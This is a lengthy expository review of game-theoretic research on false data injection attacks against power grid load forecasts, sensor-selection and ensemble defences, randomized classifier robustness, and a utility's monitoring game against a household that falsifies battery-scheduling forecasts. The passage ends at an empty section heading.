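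Big networks with strict safety margins are harder to harm. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Vulnerability Assessment of N-1 Reliable Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks*, studied a synthetic Texas grid with 2,000 buses, whose operator plans for the failure of any single component. They found attacks that would overload a line after another component had failed. They assumed, as a worst case, that the attacker had full knowledge of the network, generator costs and the operator's methods. Such an attacker would also need to know the current loads. These are not public, but *Synthesizing Grid Data with Cyber Resilience and Privacy Guarantees* (2025) warns that an attacker could calibrate an attack using a privacy-protected version of the data released for research.

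### False current load and false forecasts

The results for load redistribution do not apply directly to load forecasts. An operator knows roughly how much power its generators are producing, and this has to match the current load, so an attacker who falsifies current readings has to keep the total load the same. The false loads must also fit the measured flows on the lines. An attacker who corrupts a forecast faces neither constraint and can change the total, as in the market model. But the operator will discover the error on the forecast day and can then correct whatever can still be changed.

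Liu and colleagues come closest to combining the two. In their model, a corrupt generator owner falsifies the meter readings used to forecast load 10 to 15 minutes ahead, and the operator uses that forecast to dispatch generators. In one example on the 14-bus network, raising the reported total load from 1,200 to 1,260 megawatts increased the owner's profit from zero to $1,700 an hour. In another, moving 5 megawatts of reported load from one bus to another, without changing the total, increased the profit from zero to $460. The second attack worked only because one line had a tight limit.

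However, in these simulations Liu and colleagues set the forecast equal to the current reading at each bus. The results show how an operator responds to a false forecast, but not how hard it would be to make a real forecasting model err by that much.

### Is the game zero-sum?

In Barreto and Koutsoukos's market, money passes from the utility to the generators, so the contest between them is zero-sum. Their game, in which the defender chooses sensors at random, measures payoffs by forecast error instead of money. The defender tries to minimize the average absolute error, and the attacker tries to maximize it without raising the forecast on average. This game is also zero-sum, because Barreto and Koutsoukos define the defender's payoff as the negative of the attacker's.

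Under narrow conditions, an attacker who maximizes forecast error also maximizes the extra cost of buying power. This holds if the real-time price always exceeds the day-ahead price by the same amount, the forecast would have been perfect without the attack, and the attacker only lowers the forecast. The extra cost then equals the price gap times the absolute error.

Without these conditions, the two objectives can conflict. If the real-time price is $30, below the day-ahead price, an under-forecast saves the utility money. An attack can also make a forecast more accurate and still raise the utility's bill. Suppose the original forecast was 30 megawatt-hours too high, the day-ahead price was $40 per megawatt-hour, and the real-time price was $60. The utility would have sold the surplus at a profit of $600. An attacker who lowers the forecast by 30 megawatt-hours makes it perfect and removes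 that profit.

The direction of the errors matters too. Take two hours, both with prices of $40 and $60 and perfect forecasts before the attack:

| Change to the forecast | Average absolute error | Generators' total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Lower by 100 MWh, then raise by 100 | 100 MWh | $0 |
| Lower by 60 MWh in both hours | 60 MWh | $2,400 |

Both attacks satisfy Barreto and Koutsoukos's condition that the forecast must not rise on average. An attacker who maximizes error would choose the first and earn nothing. Similarly, in Kortmann and Cramer's factory simulations, the attack that caused the larger error in price forecasts did less financial damage.

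The game also stops being zero-sum when an attack wastes resources. In Liu and colleagues' first example, the attacker gained $1,700 an hour while generation costs rose by $1,500, from $24,000 to $25,500. In the redistribution example, the attacker gained $460 and generation costs rose by about $500. The attacker's gains are net of an assumed cost of $10 per falsified meter, which does not benefit the defender.

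The players' interests also differ over blackouts. A generating company earns nothing from power that customers never receive, so a profit-seeking attacker has reason to make power expensive without causing a shortage, while a saboteur may want the shortage itself. *A game-theoretic study of load redistribution attack and defense in power systems* models a defender who divides a security budget among substations to minimize the expected loss of load. Expected loss of load is a better measure than market profit if the likely attacker is a saboteur.

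The defence depends on the attacker's motive. In Liu and colleagues' model, the defender protects the fewest meters needed to reduce the attacker's extra profit to almost zero. On the 14-bus network, protecting the corrupt generator's own meter was enough when no line had a tight limit, and three meters were enough when one did. This would deter an attacker who wants money, but a saboteur could still attack at a financial loss.

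A defender who is unsure of the attacker's motive can still treat the game as zero-sum. Minimizing the worst possible loss limits the damage any attacker with the same budget can do, whatever the motive, though the defender may pay for more protection than a profit-seeking attacker would justify. The limit is useful only if the loss being minimized reflects the actual damage. Suppose an over-forecast of 100 megawatt-hours makes the operator start an unnecessary generator for $5,000, while an under-forecast of the same size leaves customers short of 40 megawatt-hours, which costs them $5,000 per megawatt-hour. The under-forecast does $200,000 of damage, 40 times as much, but a defender who minimizes absolute error would treat the two errors as equally bad.

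## Choosing sensors at random before the attacker moves

Barreto and Koutsoukos extend the idea behind the two-sensor game to a forecaster with many sensors. Their defender uses a random subset of the sensors, so an attacker who can corrupt a few does not know which false readings the forecaster will use.

### The game with many sensors

Let m be the number of sensors. The defender moves first and chooses, for each sensor k, a probability d_k of using it. These probabilities add up to m_d, the average number of sensors in use. The attacker sees the probabilities but not the draw, and chooses a probability a_k of corrupting each sensor. These add up to at most m_a, the attack budget. Each player draws separately for each sensor, so the chance that both pick sensor k is d_k · a_k. The average number of corrupted sensors in use is therefore

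λ = d₁a₁ + d₂a₂ + … + d_m a_m

The impact δ(S) is the error the attack causes when S corrupted sensors are in use. The attacker tries to maximize the expected impact, E[δ(S)], and the defender tries to minimize it.

Barreto and Koutsoukos assume that δ depends only on how many corrupted sensors are in use, not on which ones. They also assume that δ is increasing and concave, so each extra corrupted sensor increases the impact, but by less than the one before. The first assumption is strong because their simulated network serves both homes and businesses, and a false reading from a large business could easily matter more than one from a house.

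### Why the defender should treat all sensors alike

The expected impact is hard to work with because it depends on the whole distribution of S. Barreto and Koutsoukos replace it with δ(λ), the impact when S equals its average, λ. Since δ is increasing, the attacker then wants λ to be large and the defender wants it to be small.

The attacker's best response is to corrupt the m_a sensors that the defender is most likely to use. The defender therefore wants the m_a largest probabilities to have the smallest possible sum, which means making all the probabilities equal to m_d/m. The result is

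λ = m_d · m_a / m

Suppose the defender uses four of ten sensors and the attacker corrupts three. If the defender is equally likely to use each sensor, λ is 4 × 3/10 = 1.2. If the defender instead used three particular sensors 80 percent of the time each, the attacker would corrupt those three and λ would be 3 × 0.8 = 2.4.

The attacker gets the same λ from any three sensors if the defender treats all sensors alike. In the Stackelberg game, the defender has already committed to a strategy, so the attacker can corrupt the same three every time. That would not be an equilibrium if the players moved simultaneously, because a defender who expected an attack on sensors 1, 2 and 3 would use four of the other seven, and λ would fall to zero.

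More generally, the defender would use the m_d sensors that the attacker is least likely to corrupt. Their attack probabilities add up to less than m_d · m_a/m unless all sensors are equally likely to be attacked. To guarantee a λ of 1.2, the attacker must corrupt each sensor with probability 3/10. The proof that the two strategies form an approximate equilibrium also depends on these equal probabilities, because it assumes that neither player can improve λ by changing strategy alone.

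### How good the approximation is

Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the error. For a concave function, the average of the impacts is never more than the impact of the average:

E[δ(S)] ≤ δ(E[S]) = δ(λ)

For example, suppose the impact is the square root of the number of corrupted sensors in use, and that number is 0 or 4 with equal probability. The average impact is 1, which is less than the impact of about 1.41 when the number of corrupted sensors equals its average, 2. The defender can therefore treat δ(λ) as an upper bound on the expected damage.

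With the same square-root impact, suppose the defender draws exactly four of the ten sensors and the attacker corrupts exactly three. The number of corrupted sensors in use is 0 with probability 1/6, 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 3/10 and 3 with probability 1/30. The expected impact is

1/2 × 1 + 3/10 × √2 + 1/30 × √3 ≈ 0.98

The ceiling is √1.2, or about 1.10.

| Defender's choice | Average number of corrupted sensors in use | Expected impact |
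|---|---|---|
| All ten sensors | 3 | 1.73 |
| Four fixed sensors that the attacker knows | 3 | 1.73 |
| Exactly four sensors, drawn at random | 1.2 | 0.98 |
| Each sensor with probability 0.4, drawn separately | 1.2 | 0.95 |

The last row is slightly better for the defender because separate draws make the number of corrupted sensors in use more variable, and variability lowers the average of a concave function. An attacker who also drew separately for each sensor, with probability 0.3, would cause average damage of only 0.90 and could gain 0.05 by always corrupting exactly three, so the equilibrium is approximate. Barreto and Koutsoukos prove that neither player can gain more than ξ by changing strategy, where ξ depends on how much the gap between δ(λ) and the true expected impact can vary. They do not give a value for ξ.

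### Fewer sensors, but more weight on each

The drop from 1.73 to 0.98 depends on the assumption that each corrupted reading affects a forecast from four sensors no more than a forecast from ten. Random selection reduces the average number of corrupted sensors in use but not their average proportion, which stays at 30 percent in the example.

Suppose ten similar customers each have a meter, and the forecast of total load is the sum of the ten readings. If the attacker lowers three readings by 1 kilowatt each, the forecast falls by 3 kilowatts. If the defender instead uses only four meters chosen at random, their sum has to be multiplied by 10/4 to estimate the total. On average, 1.2 of those four readings are false, so the forecast still falls by 1.2 × 2.5 = 3 kilowatts. Random selection here leaves the attack's average effect unchanged and makes the forecast noisier.

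With the square-root impact, the defence backfires if the smaller forecasters are more than about 1.76 times as sensitive as the full one, since 0.98 × 1.76 is 1.73. Barreto and Koutsoukos recognize this problem and state a condition that the defence must meet to avoid it. The game does not guarantee that the condition holds, so they ran an experiment.

The game also takes m_d as given. If sensitivity really did not change, the defender would want to use as few sensors as possible, because λ falls in proportion to m_d and the payoffs do not include the accuracy lost when there is no attack.

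### From random draws to a fixed set of models

A defender who picked a new random set of sensors for each forecast would need a trained model for every possible set. Choosing 4 of 10 sensors would require 210 models, and choosing 55 of 110 would require about 10³². Barreto and Koutsoukos therefore approximate the random choice with an ensemble, a small set of models whose outputs the defender averages or adds.

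The defender divides the sensors into equal groups. With 12 sensors and an intended average of four per model, three models each use a different group of four. For an average of eight, three models each leave out one group. For an average of seven, the defender picks with equal probability between two ensembles, one whose models each use six sensors and one whose models each use eight.

The attacker may know the groups, so Barreto and Koutsoukos work out how it would divide the attack among them. Because δ is concave, the attacker does best by spreading the corrupted sensors evenly. Suppose there are two groups of five and the attacker can corrupt four sensors. With the square-root impact, corrupting four in one group gives an average impact of (2 + 0)/2 = 1 across the two models, while corrupting two in each gives √2, or about 1.41.

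This 1.41 equals the upper bound from Jensen's inequality. If the defender instead drew five of the ten sensors at random, the expected impact of four corrupted sensors would be about 1.37. With fixed groups, the attacker can ensure that every model contains the average number of corrupted sensors, so the defender loses the small benefit of having that number vary.

This calculation averages the impact across the models, which suits an ensemble that averages several forecasts of the same quantity. The ensemble that worked best in the experiment adds up forecasts of different quantities, so the calculation does not directly apply to it, because the errors add up too.

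### A test on 109 simulated loads

Barreto and Koutsoukos simulated June to August in GridLAB-D, a program that models local electricity networks down to air conditioners, water heaters and pool pumps. Their model network represents a moderately populated area of the United States. Their forecasters were neural networks with three LSTM layers and two simpler layers. They used 80 percent of the data to train them, 10 percent to design the attack and 10 percent to measure its effect.

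The attacker added the same bias to every corrupted load reading at a given hour. The budget limited the number of corrupted sensors, but the attacker's optimization problem had no explicit limit on the size of the bias. The attacker picked the sensors at random, so an attacker who chose the most influential ones might do more damage. For each defence, the experiment used 20 trained forecasters and repeated the random choice of sensors 20 times.

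The attacks did more harm to a single forecasting network trained to minimize squared error than to one trained to minimize absolute error. In both cases, the harm grew with the number of corrupted sensors but at a declining rate, which supports the assumption that δ is concave.

Barreto and Koutsoukos then compared the single model with three ensembles. Each ensemble had two models, and each model used half the sensors.

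| Forecaster | What each model forecasts | How the outputs combine | Impact compared with the single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, all sensors | Total load | – | – |
| Ensemble | Total load | Averaged | Larger |
| Ensemble | Half the total load | Added | Larger |
| Ensemble | The load at its own sensors | Added | Smaller |

Two of the three ensembles therefore made the forecast more vulnerable. The third made it less vulnerable, but its average error without an attack was 0.075, the highest of any forecaster.

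For the rest of the experiment, the models forecast only the load at their own sensors. Using fewer sensors per model reduced the impact of attacks but raised the ordinary error. Barreto and Koutsoukos say the error did not rise significantly, although on their plot the lowest and highest errors differ by up to about a third. They report that one load per model worked best, which means forecasting every customer separately.

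The support for that last finding is less clear. Their plots cover ensembles with roughly 20 to 90 sensors per model. They argue that the best number must be at one extreme because the ordinary error and the impact are both concave in the number of sensors, but in the caption to the impact plot they describe that curve as approximately convex. If it is convex, an intermediate number could be best.

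The best choice also depends on how often attacks happen. The defender accepts lower accuracy every day but benefits only during an attack. Suppose splitting the task raises the ordinary error by 0.015 and reduces the impact of an attack by 0.15. Splitting then reduces the average error only if attacks are under way more than a tenth of the time. A defender who worries mainly about rare, very damaging errors might split the task even if attacks were much less frequent.

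### The gain did not come from secrecy

The successful ensemble adds up models that together cover every sensor, so every false load reading enters the forecast and an attacker does not need to guess which sensors are in use. On average, m_a corrupted sensors are in use, as with the single model, rather than m_d · m_a/m. The attacks also used the forecaster's gradients, which show how its output responds to each input. The improvement must therefore have come from splitting the forecasting task.

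One likely explanation is that splitting limits how much each sensor can influence the forecast. Suppose two houses always use the same amount of power. A model of their total load could multiply the first reading by 3 and the second by −1 and still be right on all past data. If an attacker raised the first reading by 1 kilowatt, the forecast would rise by 3 kilowatts. With a separate model for each house, the same false reading would raise the total by only 1.

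This would also explain why the other ensembles did worse. A model that receives readings from half the sensors but forecasts the total load, or half of it, must infer the load at the other sensors, so it relies more heavily on the readings it has. A model that forecasts only the load at its own sensors does not have this problem, and the fewer sensors it has, the less one reading can affect the forecast of another sensor's load.

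Barreto and Koutsoukos also combined up to five ensembles, each with different groups of sensors. Adding ensembles made the set of models larger and more varied but made little difference to the attack's impact. This agrees with their theory, in which every such ensemble has the same expected impact.

The experiment is therefore good evidence for forecasting loads separately, at least on one simulated network in summer, but it does not test random sensor selection. A direct test would draw one half-sensor model for each forecast, keep the draw secret from the attacker, and compare the errors with those from averaging the same models.

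More recent work also tries to identify false readings, which the defender cannot do in the sensor-selection game. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) combines a detector with a method for repairing suspect inputs to electricity demand forecasts. Its best detector scored above 0.91 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms, and the repairs reduced the error in the attacked inputs by up to 83 percent. A defender who can detect and repair false readings has less need to leave good sensors out of the forecast.

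### Averaging does at least as well as drawing

There is a more basic reason to doubt the value of random selection when the loss is absolute error. Suppose a defender has several models, with forecasts ŷ₁, ŷ₂ and so on, and weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1. The defender can either draw model i with probability w_i or use the weighted average of all the forecasts. If y is the actual load, then

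|Σ w_i ŷ_i − y| ≤ Σ w_i |ŷ_i − y|

The left side is the error of the average, and the right side is the expected error of the random draw. The inequality holds for any set of readings, true or false. Therefore, even if the attacker knows that the defender averages, the best attack on the average can do no more damage than the best attack on the random draw.

*Estimation and convexity* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, proves more generally that if the loss is convex, a decision-maker can replace a random estimate with its mean without increasing the expected loss. A loss is convex if the loss from an average of two forecasts is never more than the average of their losses. Absolute error and squared error are both convex.

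In the two-sensor game, the defender used sensor A with probability 1/3 and sensor B with probability 2/3, and lost 3.33 on average. Suppose the defender instead averages the two forecasts, with a weight of 1/3 on A's and 2/3 on B's, and that the losses of 10 and 5 are proportional to the errors that a corrupted sensor causes. The defender then loses 10 × 1/3 = 3.33 if the attacker corrupts A, and 5 × 2/3 = 3.33 if the attacker corrupts B. The guarantee is the same, but the loss no longer varies from day to day and the defender has no random choice to keep secret.

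The same is true of the ten-sensor example. A defender who averaged all 210 four-sensor models would use every sensor and hide nothing. If each model's forecast fell by the square root of its number of corrupted sensors, the average would fall by 0.98, which is also the expected impact of drawing one model at random. The reduction from 1.73 comes from assuming that the four-sensor models are no more sensitive than the full one, not from the attacker's uncertainty.

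Averaging the models' forecasts is more accurate than drawing one at random when some forecasts are too high and others too low, because the errors partly cancel. If the actual load is 100 megawatts and two models forecast 80 and 110, drawing one at random gives an average error of 15, while averaging them gives a forecast of 95 and an error of 5. If the attack has pushed both forecasts below the actual load, the errors don't cancel and the two methods have the same expected error.

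An average is not necessarily better than the best single model. *Are Ensembles Getting Better all the Time?* (2023) shows that with a convex loss, an equally weighted average beats its worst member and does better on average than a member chosen at random. *Reducing Multi-Horizon Photovoltaic Forecast Error through Tree-Anchored Expert Combination* (2026), which concerns solar power forecasts, separates the benefit of cancellation from any extra error added by including other models. The average beats a chosen reference model only if the benefit is larger than the added error. The forecaster cannot know, when issuing the forecast, how much will cancel.

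*Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) proves that a random choice of model can have a lower worst-case loss than any fixed model in a given class. Intuitively, this happens when several models are equally good and no single input makes them all fail. An average of several models may lie outside that class, so the proof does not show that random choice beats averaging. A defender who can run only one small model at a time could benefit from drawing it at random, but a utility that can run all of its models can average them instead.

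### Why classification is different

The main arguments for random defences come from research on image classifiers. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, so its loss is 0 or 1, and two labels cannot be meaningfully averaged. The inequality for absolute error therefore does not apply to classifiers.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, studied a zero-sum game in which the attacker alters images slightly and incurs a small penalty for doing so. They proved that the game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies and that, for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a lower worst-case loss. The mixture combines the original classifier with a second one that performs well against the best attack on the first.

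In tests on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories, a mixture of two networks labelled 55 percent of images correctly under attack, compared with 42 percent for a single network trained on attacked images. The mixture was slightly less accurate on unaltered images, at 80 percent compared with 83 percent for the single network.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that this improvement came from a weak test. The attack used in the test followed the average gradient of the two networks' losses, so it could settle on an alteration that fooled neither network, even when another alteration of the same size would have fooled one. Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack that considers the networks one at a time, and the mixture did worse against this attack than the single network did.

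Their next paper explains when a mixture can help. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, consider two classifiers with error rates η₁ and η₂ under attack. Let q be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either classifier but cannot fool both with the same alteration. Drawing between the classifiers beats using the better one alone exactly when

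q > |η₁ − η₂|

The best probabilities are then one half each, and the mixture's error rate is (η₁ + η₂ − q)/2. For example, if the classifiers' error rates are 50 and 60 percent and q is 30 percent, the mixture's error rate is 40 percent. If q were only 5 percent, the defender should always use the first classifier.

According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, the attacker could always fool the second network in the 2020 mixture, and the first network had an error rate of at least 58 percent. Their formula implies that a mixture of two such networks can be right at most half the time, less than the 55 percent that Pinot and colleagues reported.

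Dbouk and Shanbhag built a better mixture by training five small networks to work together. It classified 47 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack, compared with 42 percent for one network. But mixtures of four networks had almost the same accuracy as a conventional ensemble that runs all four. The mixtures needed only a quarter of the computation, which could matter for a camera or a phone, but a utility that makes one forecast an hour has time to run several small models.

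Averaging is also less safe in classification than in forecasting. Suppose there are only two possible labels, so a classifier is right when it gives the correct label a score above 0.5. One classifier gives the correct label 0.1 on a first image and 0.6 on a second, while another gives it 0.6 and 0.1. Each is right on one image, but their average score is 0.35 on both, so the ensemble is wrong on both. A classifier drawn at random would be right half the time.

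Even so, randomness is not always necessary. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) proves that with only two labels, some fixed weighted vote of the classifiers does at least as well as any random mixture of them. This result does not extend to three or more labels. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs cases with several labels in which randomizing significantly reduces the lowest achievable error rate under attack.

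### When a shortage is all or nothing

A load forecast can resemble a classification problem if the operator cares only whether the error exceeds some limit. Suppose the operator keeps 30 megawatts in reserve and has two models, both of which would be exactly right without an attack. The attacker can lower one model's forecast.

| Attack on one model | Average the two models | Draw one model at random |
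|---|---|---|
| Lowers its forecast by 50 MW | 25 MW too low, no shortage | Shortage of 20 MW half the time |
| Lowers its forecast by 80 MW | 40 MW too low, shortage of 10 MW | Shortage of 50 MW half the time |

Against the larger attack, averaging the models guarantees a shortage, while drawing one at random causes a shortage only half the time, so drawing is better if all shortages are equally bad. If the damage is proportional to the missing power, averaging is better against both attacks, because the expected shortage is 0 megawatts instead of 10 under the smaller attack and 10 instead of 25 under the larger one.

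## Deciding how often to check the forecasts received

A utility can average several forecasts instead of drawing one at random, but it must either check its data or leave it unchecked. *Security attacks on smart grid scheduling and their defences* (Pilz, Baghaei Naeini and colleagues, 2019) presents the other 2019 game about load forecasts. It simulates a neighbourhood in which each household submits a forecast of its own demand and one household falsifies the others' forecasts to cut its bill. The utility has to decide how often to compare the forecasts it receives with its own.

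### Batteries that follow the forecasts

The households in the simulation have batteries, and software decides when to charge them, using a scheme from *A Dynamic Game Approach for Demand-Side Management* (Pilz and Al-Fagih, 2018). Before each day begins, the software in each home forecasts the household's hourly demand and sends the forecast to the utility, which adds up the forecasts and sends back the total. The price in each hour rises with the neighbourhood's total load, so each household wants to buy power when the others are buying little. The software in each home adjusts its charging plan in turn until no household can lower its bill by changing its plan alone. This is a Nash equilibrium among the households, in a separate game from the one between attacker and defender. The batteries then follow the plans all day, even if actual demand differs from the forecast.

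The result is a much flatter load. Pilz and colleagues measure flatness by the peak-to-average ratio, which is the load in the busiest hour divided by the average hourly load. On one example day, the batteries lowered this ratio from 1.69 to 1.04. Utilities want a flat load because it reduces their need for the fast-reacting generating capacity that serves the peaks.

Pilz and colleagues simulated 25 households for 365 days, and in their main results every household has a battery. They made the forecasts by adding random errors to the true demand rather than by using a forecasting model. The errors averaged 8 percent for a single household and about 2 percent for the neighbourhood's total. The simulation therefore shows how false forecasts affect the batteries, but not how a real forecasting model would respond to false inputs.

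### Changing the shape and keeping the total

The attacker is one of the households and can intercept and replace the forecasts of all the others. Once the other households' plans are fixed, the attacker changes its own plan to take advantage of them. It keeps each household's total for the day the same, so the utility can't detect the attack by checking daily totals. Load redistribution attacks also keep the total constant, but across places instead of hours. In *An Adaptive Cyber-Resilient Framework for P2P Energy Trading under Optimal Stealthy Attacks* (2026), the attacker's false changes to trades between small local grids must likewise add up to zero in every period.

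Pilz and colleagues tested two families of attack. A shift attack moves the whole forecast by four hours. A scale attack stretches or reverses the forecast around its daily mean:

false forecast = daily mean + s × (true forecast − daily mean)

With s = 2, peaks and troughs are twice as far from the mean. With s = 0, the forecast is flat. With s = −1, the forecast is mirrored around its mean, so if the mean is 2 kilowatt-hours, a household that expects to use 3 in one hour and 1 in another appears to expect 1 and then 3. Kortmann and Cramer used the same formula with s = −3 to set the target of their mirror attack on price forecasts.

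The table gives median results over the year when the attacker altered all the forecasts. Without an attack, the peak-to-average ratio was 1.12.

| Attack on all forecasts | Attacker's bill | Other households' bills | Peak-to-average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by four hours | −25.5% | +28.3% | 1.67 |
| Flat (s = 0) | −21.0% | +16.7% | 1.66 |
| Mirror (s = −1) | −35.7% | +54.0% | 2.06 |
| Stretch (s = 2) | −9.5% | +21.4% | 1.37 |

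Under the mirror attack, the other households' batteries charge when demand is already high and discharge when it is low. The neighbourhood ends up with larger peaks than if it had no batteries, and the attacker buys its power in the hours when low demand from the other households keeps the price down.

A two-hour example shows how an attack can lower the attacker's bill while raising the neighbours' bills. Suppose the price in cents per kilowatt-hour equals the neighbours' total load in kilowatt-hours, and the attacker needs 2 kilowatt-hours, too little to affect the price. Without an attack, the neighbours use 50 kilowatt-hours in each hour and pay $50 in total, while the attacker pays $1. If an attack makes them use 30 in the first hour and 70 in the second, they pay $9 + $49 = $58, or 16 percent more. The attacker buys everything in the first hour and pays 60 cents, or 40 percent less.

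This works only if households pay the price of the hour in which they use the power. The billing formula printed by Pilz and colleagues, taken from the earlier scheme, instead divides the whole day's cost among households in proportion to their total use. Under that formula, the attacker in the example would also pay 16 percent more, because it still uses 2 kilowatt-hours. Their results and their explanation of the attacker's gain both imply hourly billing, so they probably used a different formula to calculate the bills in the table.

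The attacker loses money on the stretch attack if fewer than about 55 percent of households have batteries, because the other batteries then charge harder in the same cheap hours that the attacker wants to use. The attack can even flatten the load. When 52 percent of households had batteries and the attacker stretched all their forecasts, the households' bills went up, but the ratio was 1.11, close to what the neighbourhood achieved without an attack when every household had a battery.

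### How much an hourly check prevents

The utility can check the forecasts in three ways. It can compare the neighbourhood's forecast total for the day with its own estimate, but this would detect none of these attacks. It can compare the neighbourhood's total hour by hour and raise an alarm at a discrepancy of 10 percent. Or it can compare each household's forecast hour by hour and raise an alarm at 20 percent.

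The second check removes most of the attacker's gain. To avoid the alarm, the attacker has to leave most of the forecasts alone.

| Attack | Largest share of forecasts altered without an alarm | Attacker's bill | Other households' bills | Peak-to-average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by four hours | 16% | −0.8% | +1.1% | 1.22 |
| Flat | 28% | −1.9% | +0.3% | 1.23 |
| Mirror | 16% | −1.7% | +0.9% | 1.25 |
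| Stretch (s = 2) | 28% | −1.0% | +2.3% | 1.11 |

As the attacker alters fewer forecasts, its gain falls much faster than the number altered. Mirroring the forecasts of four households, 16 percent of the total, yields less than a twentieth of the gain from mirroring them all.

The 10 percent alarm level suits a simulation in which the errors of individual households largely cancel, but real errors may cancel less. *Distribution System Load and Forecast Model* (2014) fitted day-ahead forecast errors for groups of customers of PG&E, a Californian utility, and found that they levelled off at 6.47 percent as the groups grew. In *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks in short term load forecasting* (2025), a simple method that repeats past load patterns forecast the total load of a set of households with an average error of 6.8 to 8.2 percent, and neural networks did worse. Pilz and colleagues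 set the alarm for single households above twice the typical error, because the utility's own estimate can also be wrong. The same rule would put the alarm for a neighbourhood with a 7 percent error above 14 percent, and larger attacks would go undetected.

After an alarm, the utility can tell the households to ignore the joint plan and schedule their batteries using only their own forecasts, which makes the load less flat than in normal operation. Pilz and colleagues conclude that only the strongest attacks do more harm than this response, so a utility that detected a weak attack would do better to let it happen.

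### The monitoring game

The utility can now either monitor, which means making the hourly check on the neighbourhood's total, or rely on the daily total. The attacker can make a strong attack, which the hourly check detects; a weak attack, which it misses; or no attack. In the table, the utility's payoff comes first and the attacker's second.

| | Weak attack | Strong attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
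| Monitor | −M − W, W − c_W | −M − R, −c_S | −M, 0 |
| Don't monitor | −W, W − c_W | −S, S − c_S | 0, 0 |

M is the cost of monitoring and R the cost of responding to an alarm. W and S are the utility's losses from undetected weak and strong attacks, and c_W and c_S are the attacker's costs of carrying them out. Pilz and colleagues assume that the attacker gains exactly what the utility loses, so W and S appear in both players' payoffs. They also assume that the attacker gains more from an undetected weak attack than it costs to carry out (W > c_W), and that monitoring and responding together cost the utility less than an undetected strong attack (M + R < S).

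The table is adapted from a game about intrusion detection in computer networks. That game had only one kind of attack. *A game theoretic analysis of intrusion detection in access control systems*, from the same line of research, includes sensors that detect attacks imperfectly. In the monitoring game, by contrast, the check always catches a strong attack and never raises a false alarm.

The solution depends on which attack has the higher net gain when nobody is monitoring.

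- If the weak attack does (W − c_W > S − c_S), the only pure equilibrium is a weak attack and no monitoring. The attacker has no reason to do anything the check could catch, so the utility has no reason to pay for the check.
- If the two are equal, the same pair is still an equilibrium, but the attacker would lose nothing by switching to the strong attack.
- If the strong attack does, there is no equilibrium in pure strategies. Without monitoring, the attacker makes a strong attack, so the utility starts to monitor. The attacker then switches to a weak attack, the utility stops monitoring to save money, and the cycle begins again.

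Pilz and colleagues find that all four attacks in their simulation belong to the last case, because of how quickly the gain grows with the number of households attacked. They assume that an attack's cost is proportional to that number, so the weak attack could have the higher net gain only if the attacker gained more per household from the first few households than from the rest. In the simulation, the attacker gains much less per household from the first few.

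### Solving the mirror attack

For a numerical example, Pilz and colleagues set the attacker's normal bill at 100, so a strong mirror attack gains the attacker 35.7 and a weak one 1.7. They chose the costs themselves. Altering all the forecasts costs 10, so altering 16 percent of them costs 1.6. Monitoring costs 10 and the response costs 20.

| | Weak attack | Strong attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
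| Monitor | −11.7, 0.1 | −30, −10 | −10, 0 |
| Don't monitor | −1.7, 0.1 | −35.7, 25.7 | 0, 0 |

The attacker always attacks, because a weak attack always earns 0.1. In equilibrium, each player's probabilities must give the other player's two remaining actions the same expected payoff, since a player who expected more from one action would choose it every time.

Let x be the probability that the utility monitors. A strong attack costs 10 and gains 35.7 only if the utility is not monitoring, so the attacker is indifferent when

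35.7(1 − x) − 10 = 0.1, which gives x = 25.6/35.7 = 71.7 percent.

Let y be the probability of a strong attack. Monitoring costs 10 for certain, and during a strong attack it replaces a loss of 35.7 with a response that costs 20, a saving of 15.7. The utility is indifferent when

15.7y = 10, which gives y = 10/15.7 = 63.7 percent.

The attacker makes a weak attack the other 36.3 percent of the time. The utility's expected loss is 35.7 × 0.637 + 1.7 × 0.363, or about 23.4, and the attacker earns 0.1.

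The cost of monitoring does not appear in the equation for x because it does not affect the attacker's payoffs. If monitoring became cheaper, the utility would still have to monitor 71.7 percent of the time to keep the attacker indifferent, but the attacker would make strong attacks less often. If monitoring cost 5 instead of 10, a strong attack would have to be only half as likely to make monitoring worthwhile, so y would fall to 31.8 percent. The utility's expected loss would fall to 12.5, mainly because the attacker made fewer strong attacks.

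The attacker's own costs do change how often the utility monitors. Pilz and colleagues report that the monitoring probability is at least 70 percent for any numbers that satisfy their assumptions, and that it rises as attacks become cheaper. If altering forecasts were free, the probability would be 1 − 1.7/35.7, or 95.2 percent.

The chosen costs make monitoring worthwhile only against the mirror attack. Monitoring and responding together cost 30, while the largest gain from any of the other three attacks is 25.5. A utility facing a shift or flat attack would therefore never monitor, and the attacker would make a strong attack every day.

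### Do people play such equilibria?

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the same kind of reasoning with 196 people in a Leipzig laboratory. Half of them could steal money from one another, and the other half could pay to inspect them and earn a reward for catching a thief. In equilibrium, a heavier punishment should reduce inspections from 83 percent of the time to 20 percent but leave theft unchanged at half the time.

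In the experiment, the heavier punishment reduced inspections by less than predicted, and it also reduced theft. People responded to their own payoffs more than the theory predicts. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging compliance*, also found that fines reduced violations in an inspection experiment. Standard theory predicts that bonuses for compliance will increase violations, but this effect was much weaker.

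The attacker in the monitoring game pays no fine. If it were fined 35.7 whenever the utility detected a strong attack, the equilibrium monitoring probability would fall to 25.6/71.4, or 35.9 percent. Strong attacks would be as frequent as before, and the utility would still lose 23.4. Judging by the experiments, a real attacker would probably attack less if fined. But the participants were playing for small sums, and someone who has broken into a utility's communications may calculate more carefully.

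### What a public commitment is worth

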